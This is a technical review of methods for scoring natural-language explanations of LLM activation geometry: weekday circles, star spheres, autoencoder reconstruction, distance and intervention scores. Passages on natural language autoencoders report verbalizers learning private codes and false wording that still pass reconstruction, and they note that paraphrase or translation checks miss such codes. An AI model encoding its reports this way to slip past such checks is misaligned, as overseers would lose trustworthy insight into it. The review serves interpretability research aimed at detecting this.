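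As with seven perfectly labelled latents, scrambling the order in which a model arranges the days would leave the score unchanged, because the reconstructor would learn to map "Wednesday" to its position in the scrambled model. Giving the reconstructor seven short texts, one per day, and plotting the vectors it returns could recover the model's arrangement. But the reconstructor learned that arrangement from the activation vectors, so the plot would not show whether any text described it.

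Adding "and the days lie on a circle in calendar order" to the text can't raise the score, because the rebuilt point is already in the right place. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, offers a measure that makes the reason precise. If a statement $c$ is true of a share $\mu(c)$ of activations, its informativeness is

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c).$$

If the seven days of the week are equally common, "Wednesday" is true of one activation in seven and carries $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. The statement that the days lie on a circle is about the model as a whole. If it is true, it is true whichever activation the text describes, so $\mu = 1$ and it carries 0 bits. A statement about the shape never helps to pick out one vector from the rest, so reconstruction scoring doesn't reward it.

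Training may even remove such statements. In the summer of 2026, a team at MATS, a research training programme, retrained an NLA after adding one fixed sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer learned to end each explanation with that sentence, but joint training removed it from all explanations within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The team attributes this to the 150-token limit on the texts, because the sentence took up space that could be used for words about the particular vector. A true sentence about the weekday circle would be just as constant, so training would probably remove it too.

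Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that their NLAs, which describe what an activation encodes at one point, "currently cannot provide insight into structural properties", and their first example is the geometry of representations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more broadly that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. For weekdays, the text can do both and still leave out the geometry.

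A statement about shape could raise the score if the reader had to place a point it hadn't learned. For example, a reader might have the vectors for six days and have to work out Wednesday's. Given only that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday, it can take the point halfway between them, which has the right angle but lies inside the circle and scores 0.86. If the explanation adds that the seven days form an evenly spaced ring, the reader can use the fact that such points, measured from the centre, sum to zero. Wednesday must then be minus the sum of the other six, which scores 1. The clause about the ring is therefore worth 0.14, or less if the reader can infer the ring from six points with one gap. NLA training includes no test of this kind, since the reconstructor is trained on all seven days.

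Text about several activations at once would come closer to describing geometry. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that word analogies reveal compositional structure in how NLAs map activation space to text. An accurate text about the difference between the vectors for Monday and Tuesday would describe how two positions relate, and a shape consists of such relations. However, the training reward still compares one vector with another.

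### Tests on periods, ages and prices

None of these studies restricts FVE to a known circle or curve. The closest tests check whether the text contains a quantity. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied them to blog posts by authors in three age groups and to prose from three eras between 1700 and 1920. They asked Qwen3-8B for the author's age group or the era, giving it either the document or the NLA's explanations of four to eight of the document's activations. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

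So NLA texts contain usable information about continuous quantities, but the resolution is coarse. If the three eras divide the 220 years equally, each lasts about 70 years, so a text could pass this test without identifying the decade, let alone a point on a curve of years.

Every score rose steeply over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, accuracy on historical period declined, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain the period but that stating it helps reconstruction too little to justify the extra words. Splitting FVE into subspaces shows how this can happen. Dropping a phrase that adds 0.01 in a small subspace to make room for one that adds 0.02 elsewhere improves the total. Tracking a restricted FVE for the years during training would show whether the reconstructor lost that information too.

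Accuracy on author age stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and changes to the training recipe didn't help. The activations may contain little information about age, since even Claude Opus 4.8, reading the posts themselves, was much worse at guessing age than the other attributes.

Researchers who tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B measured something close to an FVE restricted to one number. They took a maths problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and varied only the price of a can, so all variance between the versions came from that number and its consequences. For all three NLAs, the reconstructions had a larger error than the average vector over the versions, which amounts to a negative FVE. Gemma's reconstructions followed the price to some extent, but Qwen's apparently didn't follow it at all.

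A negative value can have two causes, because the error in any subspace is the sum of a constant offset and a failure to follow the variation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(h-\hat{h})\rVert^2 = \lVert P(\bar{h}-\bar{\hat{h}})\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(h-\bar{h}) - P(\hat{h}-\bar{\hat{h}})\rVert^2 .$$

On a wider set of maths problems, much of the error in Qwen's NLA was an offset of this sort. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three-quarters of the NLA's reconstructions beat the constant answer. Reporting both terms therefore makes a restricted FVE easier to interpret, since only the second depends on whether the text gives the right position.

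The maths problems also suggest a baseline that FVE lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem statements, without any activations. The vector rebuilt from the best of ten imitations was as accurate as the one rebuilt from the NLA's own text, although a single imitation usually did worse. Picking the best of ten favours the imitations, but the comparison is still a useful warning that an explanation can score well using only information from the prompt. For example, anyone who reads the prompt can write down "Wednesday". A character count would be a harder test, because the prompt doesn't contain that number.

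### Whether the text is true

NLAs are least reliable about specific details, such as an exact position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. One explanation for a passage on Korean dynastic history cited a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes a rhyming couplet whose explanation quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for themes and look for confirmation by other methods. They also trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. That check might work for a claim about a weekday, but a character count changes with every token, so a correct count should not recur.

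Reconstruction quality is only a weak signal of false details in an explanation, even though such details shouldn't help rebuild the vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results for individual passages were noisy. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. In explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when replaced.

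Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. In the weekday example, where the plane holds 2% of the variance, changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" lowers the full FVE by 0.015. Dingeto's score uses cosines rather than FVE, but his most lenient cut-off was a drop of 0.02, so if the scales are comparable, the test could miss a claim that the reconstructor uses perfectly. A score restricted to that plane would drop by 0.75 for the same change.

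Denamganaï separately tests two abilities that the reconstruction score does not distinguish: matching an explanation to its activation and detecting a single false claim in it. Using the reconstructor of one released NLA as the judge, he first compared each explanation with explanations of activations from other conversations. The correct explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. He then compared it with fluent alternatives that differed from it in a single false claim, and it scored higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. "In order on a circle" and "in scrambled order on a circle" differ in the same way, but the experiment covered only claims that one can check against the conversation. He also treated the original explanations as true, though they may have contained errors.

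In its main experiment, the MATS team tested how much the truth of the warm-start summaries matters, using Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for that model. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the explanations of 1,000 passages claim by claim, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage. With normal summaries, plausibility fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of joint training, while the FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. With summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods, final plausibility was 0.7% and final FVE was 0.68.

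That gap of 0.02 in FVE is as large as what a perfect weekday angle contributed in the earlier example, and here it separates an NLA with 7.6% plausible claims from one with almost none. The false texts still usually quoted the last token correctly and stayed near the topic. The last paragraph, which describes that token, seems to account for most of the reconstruction. An NLA with a warm start on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

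The fall in plausibility may not carry over to larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. The MATS team also notes that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 produces much more accurate text, with 64% of thematic claims and 24% of detailed ones supported, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Across these models, a higher FVE does not correspond to more accurate text.

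Even false wording can encode the position. If the verbalizer always wrote "Thursday" for Wednesday and "Wednesday" for Thursday, the reconstructor would learn the swap and $\text{FVE}_P$ would be 1. Dingeto found private codes of this general kind in all five of his standard training runs on artificial data, where he knew the true content exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. Such tests can rule out codes that depend on word choice or order, but they would miss the swapped weekdays, because translating "Thursday" as "jeudi" preserves the swap. Dingeto's remedy is to replace the reconstructor with a second one that has never trained with the verbalizer. This reduced the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23,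 while true claims kept their effect.

Another option is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. They used this reward only at the end because applying it throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges. The judge checks claims against the passage that produced the activation, so it can check whether a flight is on a Wednesday but not whether the model arranges its weekdays in a circle.

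## Stars on a sphere: scoring predicted coordinates and distances

The claim that a model arranges the weekdays in a circle is about how seven activation vectors lie relative to one another, so a score for it has to compare several inputs at once. Seven inputs are very few for such a test. Stars provide many more, and astronomers know exactly where each one lies on the celestial sphere.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 sentence openings that don't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the last token's activation vector at every layer.

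PCA reduced each vector to its first few components. A linear regression then mapped these components to the object's true position, written as a point $(x, y, z)$ on a sphere of radius 1. With eight components, the regression fits 27 numbers, nine for each of the three coordinates. To test it, the researchers took each object in turn, fitted the regression on the other 187, and predicted its position.

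In all but one model, $R^2$ (the share of variance in position that the predictions explain) reached 65 to 85% at the best layers, and the median angular error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees. A circle with a radius of 21 degrees covers about 3% of the sky, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the typical prediction lands in or near the right constellation.

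The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose activations contained much less of the sphere, even though it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree when asked directly for coordinates. So a model can give accurate positions for stars without arranging them on a sphere in its leading components.

The sphere also depends on how the prompt opens. With openings such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the signal in the top eight components almost disappeared. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose their 25 openings partly because those gave better results, which makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic. An accurate explanation would have to include this condition, as in "position on the celestial sphere, in text about what is nearby".

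### Ruling out a flat chart

Star catalogues give positions as right ascension and declination, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. A model might store just these two numbers, which would put the stars on a flat rectangular chart instead of a sphere. The two arrangements are hard to tell apart by regression because declination is almost the same as the sphere's north–south coordinate, and right ascension is correlated with another.

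They differ most at the edge of the chart. Right ascension runs from 0 to 360 degrees and then starts again, so two stars at 1 and 359 degrees are neighbours in the sky but lie at opposite ends of the chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this difference by working with distances between objects. For each pair $i, j$, they computed the squared distance $M_{ij}$ between the two vectors in the top eight components and fitted it as a weighted sum,

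$$M \approx \beta_x M_x + \beta_y M_y + \beta_z M_z + \beta_{\text{RA}} M_{\text{RA}} + \beta_{\text{Dec}} M_{\text{Dec}},$$

where each matrix on the right contains the squared differences in one coordinate. Squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, so each weight $\beta$ shows how much one coordinate contributes to the arrangement.

The fit can't separate $\beta_x$ from $\beta_{\text{Dec}}$ because the two coordinates are nearly identical. But right ascension, which belongs only to the flat chart, had a zero or negative weight, while the sphere's other two coordinates kept a strong positive weight. This is good evidence against a flat chart in the top eight components, though one could still exist in weaker components. The researchers also tested for a true three-dimensional map by checking whether more distant stars lay further from the centre. They found no consistent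 relation.

They believe that this is the first curved feature manifold of more than one dimension that doesn't split into simpler parts. But in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) had already found that a sphere fitted the representations of world cities better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. The margins were small, though, and a better fit doesn't by itself show that a sphere is irreducible.

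### Turning the regression into a score for text

The star study did not score explanations, because the researchers supplied the true coordinates. Replacing those coordinates with a simulator's predictions from an explanation would test the explanation. Nobody appears to have published a simulation score with a vector as the target. The design below combines parts of existing methods and is untested, so its scores come from calculation rather than experiments.

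The simulator reads an explanation, here "position on the celestial sphere", and gives coordinates $q_i$ for each object $i$. Let $y_i$ be the model's own vector for that object, averaged over prompts and restricted to a subspace chosen beforehand. On a training set $T$ of objects, one finds the scale $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $b$ that bring the two sets of points closest together:

$$\min_{s,R,b}\; \sum_{i\in T} \lVert y_i - (s R q_i + b)\rVert^2 .$$

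If the subspace has more dimensions than the simulator's coordinates, $R$ also chooses which directions they occupy. The same $s$, $R$ and $b$ then turn the simulator's coordinates for the remaining objects $H$ into predicted vectors $\hat{y}_j$. The score is the FVE on those objects,

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{j\in H}\lVert y_j-\hat{y}_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{j\in H}\lVert y_j-\bar{y}_T\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}_T$ is the average vector of the training objects.

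This fit runs in the opposite direction from the star study's regression, which predicted sky positions from activation vectors. The direction matters because a regression from activations can't penalise an explanation for what it leaves out. If the explanation were only "declination", the regression would have to recover only declination, which it could do very well from a model that represents the whole sphere. In the other direction, declination accounts for only about a third of the variance of points spread evenly over a sphere, so the omission lowers the score.

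However, any other variation in $y_i$ now counts as error. In many of the seven models, the strongest component separates stars from constellations, and the sphere lies mostly in the second to fourth components. A sensible subspace would leave out the first component, for the same reason that the FVE for weekdays used only the weekday plane. But choosing the subspace by regressing on true sky positions assumes the sphere in advance, so researchers should choose it using PCA or a separate set of objects.

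For stars, the simulator should be able to supply accurate coordinates. When asked directly, all the models with a thinking mode in the star study placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree. The representation itself is much less accurate, so even a true explanation with a perfect simulator would score below 1. Computing the score with catalogue positions instead of the simulator's would show the maximum possible score.

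The result for gpt-oss-120b shows why the target has to come from the model under study. A simulator given the same explanation would return the same coordinates for all seven models, but the explanation should score well on six of them and poorly on gpt-oss-120b.

### Why the fit removes the axes

With two fixed axes as targets, a true description of the weekday ring could score anything from 1 down to −1, depending on where the simulator put Monday. The fitted rotation removes this problem. Suppose one simulator gives coordinates $q_i$, and another gives the same arrangement turned by some rotation $Q$. Since

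$$R\,q_i = (RQ^{-1})(Q q_i),$$

the second fit finds $RQ^{-1}$ where the first found $R$, and both make identical predictions. Every starting angle now scores the same.

The fit should also allow mirror images. In a space with more than two dimensions, rotating a plane through a third dimension can turn it over, so "clockwise" has no fixed meaning in that plane.

Here are the scores for an ideal weekday ring when the fit uses six days and the test is the seventh, with each day left out in turn:

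| Explanation | Score on the left-out day |
|---|---|
| "evenly spaced ring in calendar order" | 1 |
| "a day of the week" (no arrangement) | 0 |
| "evenly spaced line from Monday to Sunday" | −0.15 |
| "evenly spaced ring in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday" | −0.44 |

This score finally separates true statements about the shape from false ones and from explanations that don't mention it. The false statements score below 0 because the fit finds a weak accidental pattern in six days that points the wrong way for the seventh. With more inputs, their scores would rise towards what each false arrangement explains: 0 for the scrambled ring and about a third for the line, which gets part of the week right.

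### Fits that forgive too much

A more flexible fit can give a wrong explanation a high score. If $R$ can be any matrix instead of a rotation, it can stretch one axis more than another. An explanation that describes an ellipse ten times as wide as it is tall then gets a perfect score on a circle, as it did with separate correlations. With only a rotation, one scale and a shift, it scores about 0.60 when fitted and tested on all seven days. A general linear map is reasonable if the explanation makes claims only about order and neighbours, but it can't test claims about proportions.

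Curved maps are much worse. The scrambled ring in the table puts each day at twice its true angle, so its coordinates are $u=\cos 2\theta$ and $v=\sin 2\theta$. For the seven weekday angles,

$$\cos\theta = 4u^3 - 3u, \qquad \sin\theta = 4v^3 - 3v .$$

A fit of the form $a\,u^3 + c\,u$, with the same $a$ and $c$ for both coordinates, would therefore turn the scrambled ring into the true one exactly. Fitting it to six days would give $a=4$ and $c=-3$, which would predict the seventh day perfectly, so the false explanation would score 1. Testing on held-out inputs can catch overfitting, but it doesn't help when a simple curved map connects the false arrangement to the true one.

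A similar problem arises when researchers test whether a network implements a given algorithm. They search for a map that matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the activation vector, then check whether changing those parts affects the network's output as changing the variables affects the algorithm's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even for networks with random weights, and they generalized to unseen test data.

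Restricting the maps to linear ones helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and an unrelated direction that changes a verb from "is" to "are". A map that combines the two directions can make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb. They found spurious features of this kind in pretrained models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their tests involve changing activations, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a score that only compares positions, but it is still a reason to start with the least flexible fit that the claim allows.

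### What an error in degrees costs

Berdnikov and Liokumovich report both $R^2$ and an angle, and the two are easy to relate in the ideal case. Let the true point and the predicted point both lie on a circle of radius 1, with an angle $\delta$ between them. Their squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\delta$. If the circle is centred on the average of all the points, the variance is 1, so

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - (2 - 2\cos\delta) = 2\cos\delta - 1 .$$

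An error of 30 degrees gives a score of 0.73, and an error of 60 degrees gives 0. A one-day error on the weekday circle gives 0.25, as when "Thursday" was predicted for a Wednesday. If the errors differ between inputs, the formula uses the average of $\cos\delta$. The formula also holds for a sphere if the points are centred.

It may seem harsh that a prediction within 60 degrees scores no better than always predicting the centre, since random guesses on a circle are off by 90 degrees on average and score −1. The formula assumes that the prediction commits fully to an angle. If it may instead lie at a distance $\rho$ from the centre, then

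$$\text{FVE} = 2\rho\cos\delta - \rho^2,$$

which is highest at $\rho=\cos\delta$, where it equals $\cos^2\delta$. This gives 0.75 at 30 degrees and 0.25 at 60 degrees. The fitted scale $s$ makes this adjustment by itself. If the simulator's predictions are off by 60 degrees in either direction at random, the fit shrinks its ring to half the radius. If they are always off by 60 degrees in the same direction, the rotation corrects them completely, so only inconsistent errors lower the score.

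The formula also shows why one should report both measures for the stars. If every object had an error of 12 to 21 degrees and every prediction lay on the sphere, the FVE would be 0.87 to 0.96, but the actual $R^2$ was 0.65 to 0.85. $R^2$ gives the worst predictions the most weight because it uses squared distances, whereas the median error doesn't change if those predictions get worse. The regression can also predict points inside or outside the sphere, which adds to the squared error but not to the angle.

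### Predicting distances instead

A simulator can also describe an arrangement without giving any coordinates, by predicting how far apart the inputs are. Distances don't change when one rotates or reflects the whole arrangement, so this version needs no fitted rotation. On a weekday circle of radius 1, two days that are $m$ steps apart have a straight-line distance of

$$d_m = 2\sin\frac{\pi m}{7},$$

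which is 0.87 for one step, 1.56 for two and 1.95 for three. Sunday and Monday are one step apart, so their distance is 0.87. On a line from Monday to Sunday, they would be further apart than any other pair.

The score could be the Pearson correlation between predicted and true distances over all 21 pairs of days. A simpler version would test only relative closeness, for example whether Monday is closer to Sunday or to Thursday. There are 84 such comparisons with a definite answer.

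| Explanation | Correlation of distances | Closer-day questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ring in calendar order | 1 | 100% |
| Line from Monday to Sunday | 0.48 | 81% |
| Scrambled ring | −0.50 | 33% |
| No arrangement | undefined | 50% (guessing) |

The line scores surprisingly well on the closer-day questions because its answers differ from the ring's on only 16 of the 84, all involving days on opposite sides of the weekend boundary. On all 16, only the ring's answers are correct. A test to distinguish the two should consist mainly of such questions.

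*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence that language models can estimate distances from words alone. GPT models rated how similar two sounds, colours or tastes are, given only written descriptions such as a colour's hexadecimal code. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for musical pitch and 0.89 for colours. Agreement was weaker for taste and instrument timbre, where the best models reached 0.54 and 0.42.

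They then used multi-dimensional scaling, which places items as points so that the distances between the points match the ratings. The models had only been asked to rate pairs, but the colours formed the familiar colour wheel, and the pitches formed a helix that makes one turn per octave, so that notes an octave apart lie close together. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can use this technique from psychology on language models as easily as on people.

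The same result shows that distance scores also need a baseline with no explanation, because the models produced a colour wheel without reading any explanation of another model's activations.

### Order, spacing and distance along a curve

Distances can distinguish two explanations that predict the same order. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values together with a distance between them. For the years of the twentieth century, the obvious distance is the number of years between two dates. In GPT-2 small, the years lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the date and the position on the curve.

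But the spacing doesn't match, because recent years are further apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale that places each year at $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The scale makes the stretch from 1990 to 1999 4.7 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909. The explanations "years in order, evenly spaced" and "years in order, with more room for recent ones" would do equally well on a test of order, but only the second would do well on a test of distances.

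The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the even one had failed on the same data, so a test on another model would strengthen the case. The result is still plausible, because people write more about recent years and distinguish between them more finely.

Scoring predicted distances requires choosing between distance along the curve and straight-line distance. Modell and colleagues measured along the curve, by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the link lengths on the shortest route. The two distances can differ greatly when a curve bends back on itself, as the rippled character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does. A simulator told "character counts in order along a curve" could predict distances along the curve but would get the straight-line distances wrong. However, measuring along the curve is fragile, because a single false link between two distant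 parts creates a shortcut. The researchers often had to remove such links by hand.

Questions about close neighbours avoid much of this problem, because straight-line distances and distances along the curve are nearly equal over short stretches. Bhalla and colleagues also found that nearby points had similar meanings in all the shapes they plotted. But neighbour questions don't test the large-scale shape. A curve with ripples and a curve without them have the same neighbours, so describing the ripples would not raise an explanation's score.

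Real circles may also be less regular than the ideal one. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions, the rings rose and fell along the third. The true distances between its weekdays may therefore differ from the ideal 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, in which case the explanation "an evenly spaced flat ring" would deserve somewhat less than full marks.

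### Comparing rival shapes

A single score says little about whether another shape would have done better. Tiblias and colleagues built supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) for this comparison. The researcher proposes a shape by writing down the distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ that it implies between any two labels, such as two dates. For a circle, with dates running from 0 to 1 over the year, this is

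$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta_{ij},\,1-\delta_{ij})\big), \qquad \delta_{ij}=|y_i-y_j|.$$

The "min" is what joins December to January. It is the same chord distance as on the weekday circle. Ordinary multi-dimensional scaling turns the table of distances into ideal points, and a linear regression then finds a matrix $W$ that maps the activation vectors $x_i$ as close as possible to them. The quality of the fit is the stress on inputs that the regression did not use,

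$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2},$$

where a lower value means that the distances match better.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, circles, semicircles and separate clusters, on prompts about times and dates. Generally, a circle fitted dates best and a line with logarithmic spacing fitted durations best. When the prompt asked who was born in a given season instead of who was born first, the same dates formed four clusters. As with the stars, an explanation of the shape is true only for some questions.

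To score an explanation this way, the simulator would read it and fill in the table of distances, which SMDS could use in place of a formula. Explanations that describe different shapes would produce different tables, and the explanation whose table gave the lowest stress would score best.

Different shapes can have very similar scores. The paper reports $-\log S$, so higher is better. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and clusters 0.46. Establishing most of the winners firmly took 500 rounds of resampling. One task had no winner because its only two answers were warm and cold months, and any shape can fit two clusters. The scores are probably close partly because $W$ can use any directions in the whole activation vector, so several shapes can fit well under different projections. A rotation within a subspace chosen in advance would be a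 stricter test.

### Controls

Shuffling the labels can show how much of a score comes from the fit. Tiblias and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled labels, which no shape should fit. For dates in Qwen2.5-3B, the real labels scored 2.1 better than the shuffled ones on the same scale. For times of day, the difference was only 0.07, although a circle scored best of the seven shapes. The best-scoring shape therefore may not be present.

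When scoring a text explanation, a researcher needs two shuffled controls. The first assigns the simulator's coordinates to the wrong stars, to test whether the fit can produce a good score from meaningless coordinates. The second gives the simulator an explanation of some other feature, such as "brightness as seen from Earth", to test whether the text affects the score. Both are needed because a simulator that ignores the text and always returns catalogue positions would pass the first test and fail the second.

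The rival explanations should be ones a reasonable person might propose. For stars, these include the flat chart, true three-dimensional positions and a simple division into northern and southern sky. A scrambled sphere is also useful, but beating it shows only that the order matters.

Leaving out one object at a time is a weaker test than leaving out a whole region of the sky, because some objects on the sky study's list share a name and a location with a constellation that is also on the list. These include the Orion Nebula, the Andromeda Galaxy and the Carina Nebula. When the Orion Nebula is the test object, the regression has already been fitted on the constellation Orion, and the shared word alone might place their two vectors close together. Leaving out a whole region would remove this help and also test whether the sphere continues where the fit had no points, which is much of what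 it means to call the structure a sphere.

Finally, one can test the score itself on artificial data, where the correct explanation is known. Zhang and Wang did this for scores of single latents. They made 80 artificial features with three levels of activation and paired each correct explanation with one that swapped the high and middle levels. A score called DAME rated the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, a score based on coarse activation levels did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. A geometric version of this test could place artificial inputs on circles, lines and spheres, add noise, and count how often the true shape scores higher than a scrambled one.

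Another approach would keep a text-to-vector score like that of natural language autoencoders but change what the text has to predict. Reconstruction gives the same score to a text that says only that the vector lies somewhere on a ring and a text that puts it at the ring's centre, because the best guess from either is the centre. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train with a reward for distinguishing whole distributions of possible activations, even if their averages are the same. In principle, that could give credit for describing the ring. Their evaluation measures how informative, well supported and readable the texts are, so it is still open whether the reward gives this credit for a known shape.

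## Predicting what happens when the activation is moved

A model could arrange the weekdays in a perfect ring and never use it. A description of the ring would still do well on scores based on coordinates or distances, because these only compare positions. Two existing methods, ablation scoring and intervention scoring, are based on the model's output instead. Both were built for units with a single activation, but they can be extended to a point in a plane.

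### Putting the prediction back into the model

Ablation scoring comes from Bills and colleagues and starts from the same predicted activations as simulation scoring. It substitutes them for the true ones while the model runs and measures how much the output changes. Let $f(x)$ be the normal output on input $x$, $f_{\hat a}(x)$ the output with the simulated activation in place, and $f_{\bar a}(x)$ the output with the unit held at its average. The score is

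$$1 - \frac{\sum_x D\big(f_{\hat a}(x),\, f(x)\big)}{\sum_x D\big(f_{\bar a}(x),\, f(x)\big)},$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. A perfect simulation scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Bills and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for $D$, which runs from 0 bits for identical probability distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Oikarinen and Weng used the change in loss, since they were working with image classifiers. Unlike correlation, this score depends on the scale of the predictions, so both teams first convert them into the unit's own range.

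Ablation scores are usually low. In the image classifier ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng's best explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 with the true activations but an average ablation score of 0.073. A rough calculation gives nearly the same score. With the best shift and scale, the errors of a prediction with correlation $r$ are typically $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as the errors from always predicting the average activation. If the loss changes in proportion to the error, the score is $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 0.074 for $r = 0.377$.

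To extend the score to a plane, replace the whole component of the activation vector in that plane. If $P$ projects onto the plane, $Q$ projects onto everything perpendicular to it, and $\hat y$ is the point that the explanation predicts, the new vector is

$$h' = Qh + P\hat y .$$

The comparison case uses the plane's average point instead of $P\hat y$. The rest of the formula stays the same.

This version treats near misses differently from a score based on squared distance. Suppose the model assigns all probability to one day when the activation is on the ring, and equal probability to all seven days when it is at the centre. Predicting the wrong day then gives an error of 1 bit and predicting the centre gives an error of 0.69 bits, so a wrong day scores $1 - 1/0.69 \approx -0.45$, whether it is off by one day or three. By contrast, the FVE in the plane was 0.25 for a one-day error and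 −2.80 for a three-day error.

As with reconstruction, an explanation consisting only of the word "Wednesday" could score 1 here. Adding a clause about the shape can therefore help only if the test requires using the explanation to locate a day that was left out of the fit.

### Predicting the effect of a push

Intervention scoring, from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tests explanations of what a latent does to the output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. An explanation of its effect could be short and accurate but still score badly on detection.

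The procedure adds the latent's direction to the activation vector while the model writes up to eight tokens. A second language model, the scorer, reads the result and assigns a probability to the explanation as the end of the sentence "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". Let $z$ be the explanation, $i$ a text written with the push and $g$ one written without it. The score is the average of

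$$\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g).$$

A strong enough push makes any latent look interpretable, because the model then produces the same text whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Real latents paired with their own explanations scored higher than random directions or latents with shuffled explanations. These scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so the two tests seem to pick out different latents.

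A geometric clause gains almost nothing from this formula. If $z$ is "days of the week" and $c$ is "in order on a circle", adding $c$ changes the score by

$$\log p(c \mid z, i) - \log p(c \mid z, g).$$

A text with more weekday names makes "days of the week" more likely, but once the scorer has those words, the text does little to help predict whether a mention of a circle comes next. The difference is close to zero whether the clause is true or false.

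In a plane, a push has an angle as well as a strength, so an explanation should describe the effect of pushing at each angle. This suggests reversing the simulator's task, so that it reads the explanation and a description of the move, then predicts the model's output. The order of the days would then matter, because it determines which day comes next as the angle changes. This version is untested, but several experiments have already moved activations inside a model in the way it requires.

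### Turning Monday into Thursday

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 prompts, and the same format for months gives 144. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

They fitted a linear map from the first five PCA directions at the starting day's token to an ideal circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. They did this for all six other days on each weekday prompt, giving 294 interventions. The months gave 1,584.

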